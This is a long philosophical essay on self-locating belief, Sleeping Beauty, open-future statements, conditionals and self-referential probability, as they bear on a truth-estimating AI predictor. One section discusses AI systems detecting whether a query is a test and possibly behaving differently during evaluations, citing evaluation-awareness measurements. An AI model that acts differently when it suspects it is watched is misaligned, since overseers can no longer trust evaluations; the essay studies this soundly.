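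Not everyone thinks these cases require anything new. Perry himself keeps ordinary propositions and says that what changed in the supermarket was the mental state through which he believed one. Ruth Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), argues that acting in the world does not generally depend on the relation between an indexical and its referent. She imagines creatures who each have a private name for themselves and never use indexicals. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever describe a shopper who keeps passing Superman while looking for Clark Kent, and suggest that Perry's case is the same familiar puzzle about one person with two names. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still answers yes.

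The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these objections concern words and theories of propositions, and do not cast doubt on the existence of self-locating beliefs. That seems right, as far as it matters for a truth-estimating AI. A god with a private name would still need to know whether the bearer of that name throws manna, and he could not learn this from an encyclopedia that never used the name.

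### Sleeping Beauty

Self-locating statements can be true or false at centred worlds, but that doesn't determine how to divide credence among the centres. The best-known dispute about this comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

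The argument for 1/2 is that she was certain the coin was fair, so her credence in heads was 1/2 before she fell asleep. She also knew that she would wake up at least once, so she learns nothing new by waking and has no reason to change that credence.

The quick argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga also gives a more careful argument about a single run. Beauty could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2).

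1. Suppose someone tells her that the coin landed tails. T1 and T2 feel the same to her and are in the same possible world, so she should give them equal credence. Therefore P(T1) = P(T2).
2. Suppose instead that someone tells her it is Monday. The researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking, since they only need the result on Tuesday. She would then be considering a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. Therefore P(H1) = P(T1).
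3. The three credences are equal and add up to 1, so P(H1) = 1/3.

Someone who answers 1/2 and accepts step 1 has to reject step 2, as the following credences show.

| Answer | H1 | T1 | T2 | Credence in heads after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

It seems strange to be two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads tomorrow, but the answer 1/3 also has an awkward consequence. On Sunday, Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in heads and is certain that on Monday her credence will be 1/3, even though she will have learned nothing that rules out any possible world and her memory will be working perfectly. Elga accepts this change and attributes it to her position in time becoming relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, and 1/3 is the weighted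 average.

The disagreement seems to come from different views about what rationality requires. In a 2009 talk, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argued that the answer depends on whether there are genuine norms connecting a person's beliefs at one time with their beliefs at another. He thinks 1/2 is the most plausible answer if such norms exist, and that the answer is 1/3 if they don't. The coin's fairness doesn't obviously settle the question. In *Centering the Principal Principle*, Wilhelm argues that standard versions of the rule that credences should match known chances lead to clearly irrational credences in cases like this one, and he proposes a version that gives chances to centred propositions too.

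Scoring rules don't settle the matter either. Suppose Beauty reports the same probability p for heads at every waking, and the researchers grade her with the Brier score. If they add up the penalties from all wakings, her expected total is

½(1 − p)² + ½(2p²),

because tails produces two penalties. This is lowest at p = 1/3. If they grade her only once per experiment, the expected penalty is

½(1 − p)² + ½p²,

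which is lowest at p = 1/2. The Brier score is supposed to have a single best answer for each forecaster, but here the best answer depends on how often the researchers count it. This doesn't prove that both credences are equally good, since one could argue that accuracy at each waking is what really matters. But somebody has to make that argument, and the facts about the coin won't do it for them.

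A self-locating statement can have a definite truth value at each centre and still have no agreed probability. Even "The coin landed heads", which contains no indexical, has a disputed probability when Beauty assesses it. Both sides agree that, for someone outside the experiment, the probability that the coin lands heads is 1/2, and that over many repetitions about one third of the wakings will follow heads. A truth-estimating AI can therefore assess both statements from outside the experiment without adopting a theory of self-location.

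### What is today's date?

A Predictor with no memory and no clock is in roughly Beauty's position whenever someone asks it the date. It can infer that the date is later than the newest record in its dataset, but not by how much. Suppose the data end in December 2025, the developer releases the system in June 2026, and people use it for a year. A sensible answer would spread its probability over that year of use, perhaps with more weight on the busier months, instead of naming December 2025, which would be wrong every time.

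Existing language models tend to give something like that wrong answer. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. They asked for the current year directly, and they checked whether the model continued openings such as "In 2021 there" with "was" or "will". The second method takes the present to be the year at which the past tense stops being the likelier choice. In 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, that year was on average only 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

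The researchers then told a small model what year it was, testing each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. After some training with such announcements, the model gave the announced year 94.6% of the time. But the year implied by its verb tenses matched the announced year only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Results for other models varied widely, and larger models were not consistently better. The best of them shifted its tenses correctly for 53.3% of the years, and several did so for less than 2%. Retraining a model on text with altered dates, or editing its weights, also failed to reliably shift both the stated year and the verb tenses together.

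This suggests that supplying the date in the prompt is not always enough. A model might correctly repeat that it is 2030 and still treat an election in 2028 as a future event. Asking about "the election of November 2028", with an explicit date for the question, is safer than asking about "the next election" because the answer depends less on how the model interprets "next".

### Is this query a test?

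Developers test AI systems, and a system that can recognise a test might behave differently during it. "This query is a test" contains the indexical "this query", which someone with access to the logs can replace with a specific description: "The query that reached server 12 at 14:03 UTC on 5 March 2027 came from a safety evaluation." That statement is true or false, and its probability depends on evidence such as the wording of the query and how often evaluators use that server.

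If the system isn't told the server and time, it can face the same problem as Sleeping Beauty. For example, a user might send a query on Monday. The developer then tosses a fair coin and, if it lands tails, sends the identical text on Tuesday as a test. The system receives only the text. Anyone who answers 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty should assign 1/3 to "this query is a test". Anyone who answers 1/2 and divides the tails cases equally should assign 1/4. A reliable timestamp removes the disagreement, since the probability is 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday.

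Researchers have measured how well current models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that labelled it a test. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the weakest models gave the test a higher score about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could also distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the internal activity of all six models they studied.

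These measure ranking, and a model that ranks well can still give poor probabilities. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real queries. If half of all queries are tests, a flagged query has an 80% chance of being one. If only one query in a thousand is a test, the chance falls to about 0.4%. A model can't learn much from the mix of transcripts in a benchmark about the mix a deployed system will receive, so it would need another source for that figure. The content of the query can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some risks only arise in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI systems, so a model that receives such a task could reasonably suspect a test.

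Li and colleagues also avoid the self-locating part of the question by asking about "the above conversation". The model reads this as a finished transcript, so it can answer without knowing anything about its own situation. Even then, the answers depend heavily on the wording. On transcripts from two benchmarks built around realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation for the interaction, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about the interaction's origin. Both answers might be reasonable, since a benchmark can contain a task that somebody once needed done. Replacing "this query" with a server and a time specifies which query the statement is about, but someone still has to decide whether "a test" describes where the query came from or what it is for.

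## Statements about an open future

Replacing "today" or "now" with a date fixes which day a statement is about, but that day may be in the future. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, Aristotle asked whether it makes sense to call a sentence true or false when it concerns a future event that may or may not occur, such as a sea battle tomorrow. Philosophers call such a sentence a future contingent, meaning that what it predicts is neither impossible nor inevitable. "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" is a future contingent if the present state of the world and the laws of nature leave that day's weather open.

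### From truth to inevitability

If it is already true that there will be a battle tomorrow, it can seem that nobody is able to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* sets out a medieval argument to that effect, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Either there will be a battle tomorrow or there will not.
2. If there will be one, then it was true yesterday that there would be a battle in two days.
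3. Nobody can now change what was true yesterday, so that truth is inescapable.
4. If it is inescapable that yesterday a battle was two days off, then tomorrow's battle is inescapable too.
5. The same reasoning applies if there will be no battle.
6. So whatever happens tomorrow is inescapable.

Richard of Lavenham, writing around 1380, saw four possible responses, which were to accept the conclusion or to deny step 1, step 2 or step 3. He denied step 3, as William of Ockham had done earlier in the century. Ockham thought that facts about the past are beyond anyone's control only if they don't depend on the future. If it rained yesterday, nothing anyone does now can change that. But "Yesterday it was true that there would be a battle in two days" is only superficially about yesterday, because its truth depends on what the admirals do tomorrow. If they call off the battle, it was never true.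 On this view, it can be true today that there will be a battle tomorrow, even though the battle is not yet settled.

### Positions on the open future

Modern versions of the debate use a picture that Saul Kripke suggested to the logician Arthur Prior in a 1958 letter. The picture represents time as a tree, with a single trunk for the past and a branch for each way things could go from here. A history is one complete path through the tree. Suppose someone will toss a coin at noon tomorrow, that nothing about the present determines how it lands, and that it cannot land on its edge. The coin then lands heads in some histories and tails in the others, and the positions differ over what it would take for "The coin will land heads" to be true today.

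Ockham's modern followers hold that one history is actual, though not yet inevitable. Their opponents Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green called this history the "thin red line". They objected that people also talk about what would have happened next if a coin had landed the other way, so every moment in the tree needs its own line, even moments that never come about. They then argued that the lines of earlier and later moments would have to coincide, which would leave no branches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the lines need to coincide only where the later moment lies on the earlier moment's line, and Belnap came to accept this weaker rule as plausible. Some oddities remain, including one in the simplest version of the theory. When the red line runs through heads, this version implies that if the coin had landed tails, it would have been false beforehand that it was going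 to land tails.

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz instead gave future contingents a third truth value, "undetermined". In his system, joining two undetermined statements with "or" produces another undetermined statement, so "There will be a battle or there will not" is undetermined. Prior pointed out that changing the rule for "or" would not help. As long as the value of the whole depends only on the values of its parts, "battle or no battle" must get the same value as "battle or battle", even though only the first seems safe to assert.

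Richmond Thomason avoided this by applying supervaluation to the tree, treating each history that is still possible as an admissible way of completing the facts. "The coin will land heads" is neither true nor false, but "It will land heads or it will land tails" is true because every history contains one or the other.

Prior himself favoured the view that future contingents are all false, which he named after Peirce. Its fullest defence is Todd's *The Open Future* (2021). Todd argues that nothing in the present makes one branch the actual one, and that "will" means something like "on every available branch", so "The coin will land heads" and "The coin will land tails" are both false. He avoids a contradiction by distinguishing "It is not the case that the coin will land heads", which is true, from "The coin will not land heads", which is false. He compares this to "I don't want to go to your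 party", which listeners take to mean that the speaker wants to stay away, although strictly speaking the speaker might have no preference. Wasserman (2025), in *Todd on the open future*, objects that Todd does not need his premise about missing future facts and has not supported his premise about "will".

On the last position, whether a statement is true depends on when someone assesses it. MacFarlane, in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, points out that once a sea battle is raging, it is hard to deny that whoever predicted it yesterday said something true. Todd's view implies that the prediction was false. On MacFarlane's account, the prediction is neither true nor false when assessed yesterday, but true when assessed during the battle.

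| Position | "The coin will land heads" | "It will land heads or it will land tails" |
|---|---|---|
| Thin red line | True or false | True |
| Łukasiewicz's third value | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Thomason's supervaluation | Neither | True |
| All false (Todd) | False | False |
| Relative truth (MacFarlane) | Neither, as assessed today | True |

The thin red line and Todd's view both make the forecast either true or false, as the Scientist AI design requires, but on Todd's view every future contingent is false. On MacFarlane's account, even a dated forecast is at first neither true nor false and later becomes one or the other, so dating a statement doesn't give it the unchanging truth value it was supposed to.

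### The zero-credence argument

The positions that deny forecasts any truth today seem to leave nothing for a forecaster to estimate. The argument has two premises:

1. A person's credence in a statement is their credence that it is true.
2. No future contingent is true now.

Therefore, anyone who is certain that premise 2 is true and that the toss is open should give both "The coin will land heads" and "The coin will land tails" a credence of 0. But "The coin will land heads or tails" holds on every branch, so its credence should be 1. That breaks axiom 3, since 0 + 0 is not 1. Supervaluation produced the same kind of shortfall for the rain forecast, but here it is 1 instead of 0.1.

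Assigning credence 0 to both heads and tails also has bad practical results. Someone who priced tickets by these credences would give away one ticket that pays a dollar on heads and another that pays a dollar on tails, and so lose a dollar on every toss. Over many fair tosses, a forecaster who always reported 0 for heads would have an average Brier penalty of about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for one who always reported 0.5.

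Łukasiewicz's third truth value, "undetermined", leads to a different absurdity. If it counts as ½, and credences are averages of truth values, then anyone who is certain that a forecast is open must give it a credence of 0.5. That happens to be right for a fair coin, but they would also have to give 0.5 to a particular ticket winning a thousand-ticket lottery.

Cariani and Santorio (2018), in *Will done Better*, show that the problem extends well beyond Todd's view. In their example, Cynthia comes to work in a Warriors cap, a Giants cap or no cap, each with probability 1/3, so the natural credence in "Cynthia will wear a Warriors cap tomorrow" is 1/3. But many linguists have analysed "will" as meaning "in all the likeliest futures" or "in all the most normal futures". If those futures include some with each cap, the statement is certainly false on these theories too, and our credence in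 it should be 0. Cariani and Santorio credit Belnap and colleagues with a similar point about bets. A bet that it will rain differs from a bet that rain is inevitable, since it could rain without having been inevitable.

### Accepting the zero

Todd accepts the conclusion. He says that if it is objectively possible that it won't rain tomorrow, the right credence in the claim that it will rain is 0. In a passage that MacFarlane quotes, Todd separates the probability of that claim from the probability of rain, which reflects how strongly the world currently tends to produce rain. On this view, "The coin will land heads" has probability 0, although the coin still has a 0.5 tendency to land heads.

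Todd's view at least avoids breaking axiom 3. He also counts "It will land heads or it will land tails" as false, so its credence is 0, which equals the sum of the credences in its two parts. He treats "It will be the case that the coin lands heads or tails" as a different statement, which keeps its credence of 1. His credences are consistent, but they're useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella, which requires the tendencies instead.

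MacFarlane has two objections to using tendencies. The first is that "It will probably rain" would become a kind of idiom, which people would have to learn separately from "will" and "probably". That would make it hard to explain how anyone understands a sentence like "It's likely that either it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow", where a single probability covers both the past and the future. The second is that credences often don't match any tendency. Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.8 towards one side, and you have no idea which. Your credence in heads should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, but the coin's tendency to land heads is either 0.8 or 0.2.

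The second objection matters more for a truth-estimating AI, because most of its uncertainty about the future will be of this mixed kind. Its probability of 0.05 for rain in Montreal would combine whatever is really open about the weather with everything the system doesn't know about the climate in 2030.

### Denying that no forecast is true

A believer in the thin red line rejects premise 2. On this view, either heads or tails is part of the actual history and a forecaster doesn't know which, so 0.5 is an ordinary credence about an unknown fact. "Heads or tails" correctly gets probability 1.

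The Ockhamist reply is the simplest, and it treats the future exactly like the past. But it needs a fact about tomorrow's toss that nothing in the present accounts for, which Todd calls the grounding problem. Ockhamists can say that tomorrow's toss will account for it, but that satisfies only people who think tomorrow's events are real enough to make statements true today.

Cariani and Santorio try to get the same credences without requiring such a fact. They treat "will" as a word that selects one history, the way things will actually go, so that a sentence containing it means that the rest of the sentence holds in that history. Because "will" selects a single history, "It will not rain" and "It is not the case that it will rain" are equivalent, as most people would expect. "The coin will land heads" corresponds to the set of worlds in which the coin lands heads, so anyone who gives those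 worlds a total weight of 0.5 gives the statement a probability of 0.5. The statement about Cynthia's Warriors cap gets 1/3 in the same way.

They allow for an open future by saying that it may be indeterminate *which* history is the actual one. Each candidate history makes the forecast either true or false, so a forecaster can't be sure that it isn't true, and premise 2 fails again. MacFarlane finds this intriguing but doubts that anyone understands the indeterminacy involved. It has to mean more than that several futures are possible, since all sides agree on that. He also doesn't think it can be like the indeterminacy of a word such as "heap", which he thinks comes from speakers not having decided where to draw a line. Nobody supposes that deciding how to use words could settle a coin toss.

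Cariani and Santorio say it is unclear what the probability of one future means if several are equally real, and they simply assume that such probabilities make sense. Their theory therefore shows that the meaning of "will" doesn't force anyone to give forecasts a credence of 0, but it doesn't explain what a credence of 0.5 in an open matter is about.

### Denying that credence is credence in present truth

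The alternative is to reject premise 1. When people say they are 50% confident of heads, they might be estimating the truth value the forecast will have once the coin has landed. This fits how forecasts are scored, since nobody grades a forecast until its truth value is available. It also fits MacFarlane's account, on which someone tomorrow can correctly call today's forecast true. The forecast of heads gets 0.5 because its later truth value is equally likely to be 1 or 0.

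But "The forecast will be true tomorrow" is also a future contingent. If the zero-credence argument works against "The coin will land heads", it works equally against the statement about the forecast. The appeal to later truth first needs an account of how to divide confidence among the possible outcomes.

In *Credible Futures*, Iacona and Iaquinto (2021) show how to assign probabilities to statements about an open future. They give each possible continuation of the present a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A statement's credibility, their term for how reasonable it is to believe the statement, is the total weight of the continuations on which it is true. If there is one heads continuation and one tails continuation, each with weight 0.5, then "heads" and "tails" each have credibility 0.5, and "heads or tails" has credibility 1. They prove that credibilities obey the axioms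 of probability.

A statement can be highly credible and still false without any paradox. Suppose there are ten equally weighted continuations of today, and you have breakfast tomorrow in nine of them. "I will have breakfast tomorrow" has a credibility of 0.9, even if an earthquake then destroys your kitchen and the statement turns out false. The continuations represent what is possible as far as someone knows, so this approach also handles the coin with the unknown bias, as long as it includes some continuations for each possible bias.

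This works only if "will" is evaluated on one continuation at a time. If "The coin will land heads" meant that the coin lands heads on every continuation, the statement would hold on none of them, and its credibility would be 0 again. *Postsemantic Peirceanism* (Iacona and Iaquinto 2023) shows how someone could still say that all future contingents are false. It moves the requirement that all continuations agree from the meaning of "will" to the definition of plain truth. "The coin will land heads" then holds on half the continuations, which gives it a credibility of 0.5, but it is false because it doesn't hold on all of them.

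A drawback of this theory is that a forecaster can be certain that a statement is false and still have a credence of 0.5 in it. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because "It is not the case that the coin will land heads" is also false on this theory and also gets a credence of 0.5. Nobody has to say that the coin won't land heads but probably will. But calling such a statement "false" then means only that the matter is not settled. The output of a truth-estimating AI built on this theory would be the share of possible futures, by weight, in which things go as the statement says, not the probability that the statement is true.

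### Complete assignments of truth values

In each possible world of the Scientist AI design, every statement-variable has a value, including those about 2030. Bengio and colleagues say the truth value of the Montreal statement is currently "unknown", which suggests there is already a value to know. Each world represents a single course of events from beginning to end, much like one history in Prior's tree, so none of the worlds contains an open future.

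The design's causal models represent chance with separate noise variables. For a fair coin, the noise could be one random bit, with the coin landing heads if the bit is 1 and tails if it is 0. A complete world includes the value of that bit, so the coin's result is fixed in every world. Heads has probability 0.5 because the worlds where the bit is 1 get half the total weight. The model therefore represents an outcome that is open in the tree as uncertainty about which world is actual.

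Bengio and colleagues' mathematics doesn't assume a thin red line, because nothing in the calculation marks one world as actual. Even the "true" probability measure in the formal paper is a measure over all the worlds, and it gives heads a probability of 0.5 for a coin that depends on one random bit. Someone who believes in the thin red line can say that one of these worlds is the real one, while someone who doesn't can treat the worlds as Iacona and Iaquinto treat continuations and get the same probabilities from the same weights.

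Scoring requires even less, because the Brier score uses the value of y after the toss, and all the positions agree that the coin has landed one way or the other by then. For dated forecasts of ordinary events, then, complete assignments are a convenience, and using them involves no metaphysical commitment unless someone describes the output as the probability of a fact that already exists.

It also helps that Bengio and colleagues write statements without "will", as in "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The system then needs a theory of "will" only to translate users' questions, not to interpret its own variables. Cariani and Santorio's account supports translating by dropping the word, because on their theory a simple "will" sentence and the same sentence without "will" are true in the same possible futures.

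The convenience has limits for statements about openness itself. "It is already settled that the coin will land heads" is a claim about the present, and for an open toss its probability is 0, while the probability of heads is 0.5. A system that confused the two would assign a probability of 0 to every uncertain forecast. "It is already true that the coin will land heads" is harder to assign a probability to. An Ockhamist would give it 0.5, and Todd would give it 0. No observation of the coin could show which of them is right, since they expect the same results.

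The design also makes Ockham's position awkward to express, because Bengio and colleagues require that causes never come later than their effects. Suppose the system had a variable, dated today, for "It is true today that the coin will land heads tomorrow". On Ockham's view its value depends on tomorrow's toss, so the toss would have to be among its causes, which the rule forbids. The simplest solution is to date each statement by the event it describes, not by the day on which someone calls it true. The system would then have one variable for the toss and no separate variable for whether today's forecast of it is already true.

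## Conditionals, and statements about the system's own answers

Besides the Montreal forecast, LawZero gives a second sample query for the Predictor, a conditional in which a user says that doing {X, Y, Z} will yield 5 grams or more of a deadly toxin. The Predictor answers 0.55, which LawZero explains as the chance that the steps succeed. It is harder to say what the sentence would have to mean for 0.55 to be the probability that it is true. More precise wording would not remove this difficulty, which comes from the mathematics of probability. Statements about the system's own answers cause a different problem, since giving the answer can change whether the statement is true.

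### Two answers for one die

When someone rolls a fair die, most people would give the statement "If it lands even, it lands six" a probability of 1/3, because six is one of the three even numbers. This is the conditional probability of a six given an even number.

The sentence can also be read as what logic textbooks call a material conditional, meaning "It does not land even, or it lands six". That is true if the die shows 1, 3, 5 or 6, so its probability is 2/3. The material conditional is also the usual way to build an "if" out of "not" and "and", the basic connectives in the Scientist AI's formal language.

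The material conditional gives strange results when the if-clause is unlikely. Suppose the probability that the user ever does X, Y and Z is 0.01, and the steps work 55% of the time. Then "If I do {X, Y, Z}, then I will produce the toxin" has probability 0.99 + 0.0055 = 0.9955, mostly because the user will probably never try. "If I do {X, Y, Z}, then I will *not* produce the toxin" has probability 0.9945 for the same reason.

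Learning a material conditional can never make its if-clause more likely. For example, someone who learns "not even, or six" about a fair die roll is left with 1, 3, 5 and 6, so the probability of an even number falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Yet *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues, 2019) analyses a case in which learning "if A then C" should intuitively raise the probability of A.

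Users can get the conditional probability by entering "It lands even" as the context and "It lands six" as the statement. But the training data also contains if-sentences. A chemist who writes "If you heat the compound, it decomposes" is making a claim, so the design needs a latent variable for whether the whole sentence is true. It would be convenient if the probability of that variable always equalled the conditional probability.

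### Lewis's triviality result

David Lewis proved in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, the probability of "if A, then B" cannot always equal the probability of B given A. *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (2022) identifies two premises in his argument. The first is that a sentence's probability is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. The second is that conditioning an acceptable probability function on new information gives another acceptable one.

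Write A → C for "if A, then C". Suppose that P(A → C) = P(C | A) for every acceptable function, a claim that philosophers call Adams's thesis after Ernest Adams. Suppose also that A is compatible both with C and with not C. The proof, which *Extension of Boolean algebra by a Bayesian operator* (2011) gives in compact form, then goes as follows:

1. By the law of total probability, P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) × P(C) + P(A → C | not C) × P(not C).
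2. Someone who learns C has a new probability function, and Adams's thesis applies to that function too. So P(A → C | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1.
3. In the same way, P(A → C | not C) = P(C | A and not C) = 0.
4. Putting these values into line 1 gives P(A → C) = P(C).
5. By Adams's thesis, P(A → C) is also P(C | A). Therefore P(C | A) = P(C).

The last line means that learning A never changes the probability of C. For the die, it would mean that 1/3 equals 1/6.

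You can see the problem by trying to choose the faces on which "If it lands even, it lands six" is true. The sentence should have probability 1/3, so it must be true on two of the six faces. Someone who learns that the die shows six should give it probability 1, so six must be one of those faces. But it should get probability 0 from someone who learns that the die doesn't show six, so it can't be true on any other face.

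Lewis's result shows that no truth conditions for an if-sentence make its probability equal the conditional probability whatever anyone learns. It doesn't show that if-sentences lack truth conditions, since the material conditional has clear ones. Both of Lewis's assumptions hold in the Scientist AI design, because each statement corresponds to a set of worlds and the target answers change by conditioning. The probability of a statement-variable for a whole if-sentence therefore can't always match the answer that Q(y | x) is supposed to give.

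### Replies to Lewis

Adams, and later the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, held that conditionals have no truth conditions. On their view, a person who accepts "If it lands even, it lands six" to degree 1/3 is 1/3 confident of a six under the supposition that the die lands even, rather than 1/3 confident that some proposition is true. This explains why 1/3 seems right even though no set of faces fits the conditional. The main difficulty is that conditionals also occur inside longer sentences, such as "Either the die is loaded, or if it lands even it lands six". The usual rules for "or" combine truth conditions, so Adams and Edgington need some other account of what the longer sentence means.

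If they are right, requiring every statement to be true or false would exclude LawZero's own sample query, even though 0.55 is a useful answer to it.

*Certain and Uncertain Inference* keeps truth values but uses three of them. "If it lands even, it lands six" is true if the die shows six, false if it shows two or four, and neither if it shows an odd number. Its probability is the weight of the cases where it is true divided by the weight of the cases where it is true or false, which is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. This works like a bet on six that is refunded if the die lands odd. Refunds made the price of the rain ticket measure a different quantity, confidence *given that* the question has an answer, but for a conditional that is the quantity people want.

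Sanfilippo and colleagues reject a principle called import-export, which treats "If B, then if A then C" as equivalent to "If B and A, then C". Lines 2 and 3 of the proof depend on this principle. In their approach, a conditional is a quantity that can take values between 0 and 1. For the die, it is worth 1 on a six, 0 on a two or four, and 1/3 on an odd number, like a ticket whose buyer gets the price back. Given that the die does not show six, its average value is (2/5 × 0) + (3/5 × 1/3) = 1/5, whereas line 3 requires 0. Line 1 then gives (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 1/5) = 1/3, as it should. But the value on an odd number is the forecaster's own conditional probability, so the quantity depends on the forecaster as well as the die.

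*Extension of Boolean algebra by a Bayesian operator* avoids the result by constructing conditionals outside the original collection of events, which blocks the calculations in lines 2 and 3. The bar in Q(y | x) is similar, since it separates two statements without being part of either. It therefore seems best to split a simple if-sentence into a context and a statement. For the chemist's claim, a more useful latent variable might be an ordinary fact about the compound, such as the temperature at which it decomposes.

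### Supposing something and bringing it about

Splitting the toxin sentence in this way leaves another ambiguity, because the action in "if I do {X, Y, Z}" could be one that people choose to take or one that somebody makes them take. Suppose 80% of the people who try the procedure are trained chemists, who succeed 65% of the time, and the others succeed 15% of the time. The success rate among people who try it is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.55. But if somebody makes a random member of the public follow the steps, and 1% of the public are trained chemists, the chance of success is 0.01 × 0.65 + 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.155.

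The first number comes from conditioning, where learning that someone tried the procedure is evidence that they are a chemist. The second comes from an intervention, written do(x) in standard notation, which makes something happen in a way that gives no evidence about its usual causes. A user deciding whether to try the procedure wants to know the effect of doing it, given what they already know about their own training.

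Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to answer queries about interventions on its own published predictions. Suppose it published a probability of 0.9 that a bank will fail. Conditioning on that fact should make people more suspicious of the bank's past accounts, since the system presumably had a reason for its estimate. Intervening to set the published figure to 0.9 can change what depositors do next, but not what the accounts already contained. Bengio and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, their formal language does not yet include the do-operator, and leave a full treatment for later work.

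Even with interventions, some counterfactuals have no clear truth value. The philosopher W. V. Quine compared "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" with "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French". The composers' biographies give no reason to prefer either sentence. We can use a causal model to work out what would follow from making Bizet Italian or making Verdi French, but "had been compatriots" doesn't specify which change to make. A system could assign 0.5 to each sentence, but it is unclear what fact that number would estimate.

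### A statement about its own probability

Suppose a user enters "The probability you output for this statement is below one half". Any output below 0.5 makes the statement true, and any output of 0.5 or above makes it false. If the system outputs 0.3, for example, the statement is true and the system should have output 1, but outputting 1 would have made the statement false. Anyone who sees the system's answer can therefore give a better one, whatever number it outputs.

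The Brier penalty is smallest, at 0.25, when the system outputs exactly 0.5, and the statement is then false. But a system that knows it will output 0.5 also knows that the statement will be false, so 0.5 is not an honest report of its confidence.

This resembles the liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false. The logician Alfred Tarski used the paradox to prove that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a predicate that applies to all and only its own true sentences. The statement about the system's output is less paradoxical in one way, because it has an ordinary truth value once the system has answered, but the system can't give an answer that matches that value.

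A common response to Tarski's theorem is to arrange languages in levels, so that each can describe truth only in the levels below it. Bengio and colleagues build their formal language in a similar way, starting with basic statements and adding statements about released predictions in stages. Each new statement describes the answer to a query from an earlier stage, so none can refer to its own answer.

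Ordinary descriptions can still get around this. "The answer that server 12 returns at 14:03 is below one half" doesn't mention itself and is usually harmless, but it becomes self-referential if a user sends it to server 12 at 14:03. Whoever prepares the queries could not detect this from the sentence alone.

### Probability in place of truth

Another response is to allow the self-reference but give up a little precision. In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, announced such a result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*. They showed that a language that can't contain its own truth predicate can still contain a symbol for its own probabilities.

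*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why a system can't know its own probabilities exactly, though ideally it would. Exact knowledge would mean that the system's probability for a sentence lies between a and b if, and only if, the system is certain that it does. The problem comes from a sentence G that means "The system's probability for G is less than 1". If that probability is less than 1, the system is certain that it is, so it is certain of G and the probability is 1, which is a contradiction. If the probability is 1, the system can't be certain that it is less than 1, so it can't be certain of G, which is again a contradiction.

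Christiano and colleagues therefore keep only one direction of the rule. If the probability of a sentence really lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. For a sentence G that means "The probability of G is less than p", the probability must then be exactly p:

- If it were above p, the system would be certain of that and hence certain that G is false, so the probability would be 0.
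- If it were below p, the system would be certain of G, so the probability would be 1.
- If it is exactly p, the system is certain that it lies within any margin of p, however small, but not whether it is slightly below p. No contradiction follows.

For the user's statement, p is one half, so the answer is 0.5. The proof that such an assignment of probabilities exists matches each assignment with the set of assignments that describe it correctly in this sense. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, but doesn't provide a way to compute it.

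A system whose probabilities satisfy the weakened rule can't be certain that they always do, because that certainty would lead to another contradiction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that such a system must give probability zero to every standard theory of arithmetic, meaning one that fits the ordinary whole numbers. For G with p = 1, the system is certain that G's probability is below 1 but above 0.9, 0.99 and so on. No ordinary fraction fits that description, so the system has to believe in a number that is below 1 by less than any ordinary fraction.

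Saul Kripke's theory of truth allows paradoxical sentences to be neither true nor false. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) extends this theory to sentences about probability, so some claims about a system's own probabilities can also lack a truth value.

### Markets for paradoxical statements

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, reaches a similar answer with an algorithm. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, so it can give the statement about the distant digit of pi a probability of 0.1. It treats probabilities as market prices, where a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement turns out true. The prices must prevent any efficiently computable trading strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

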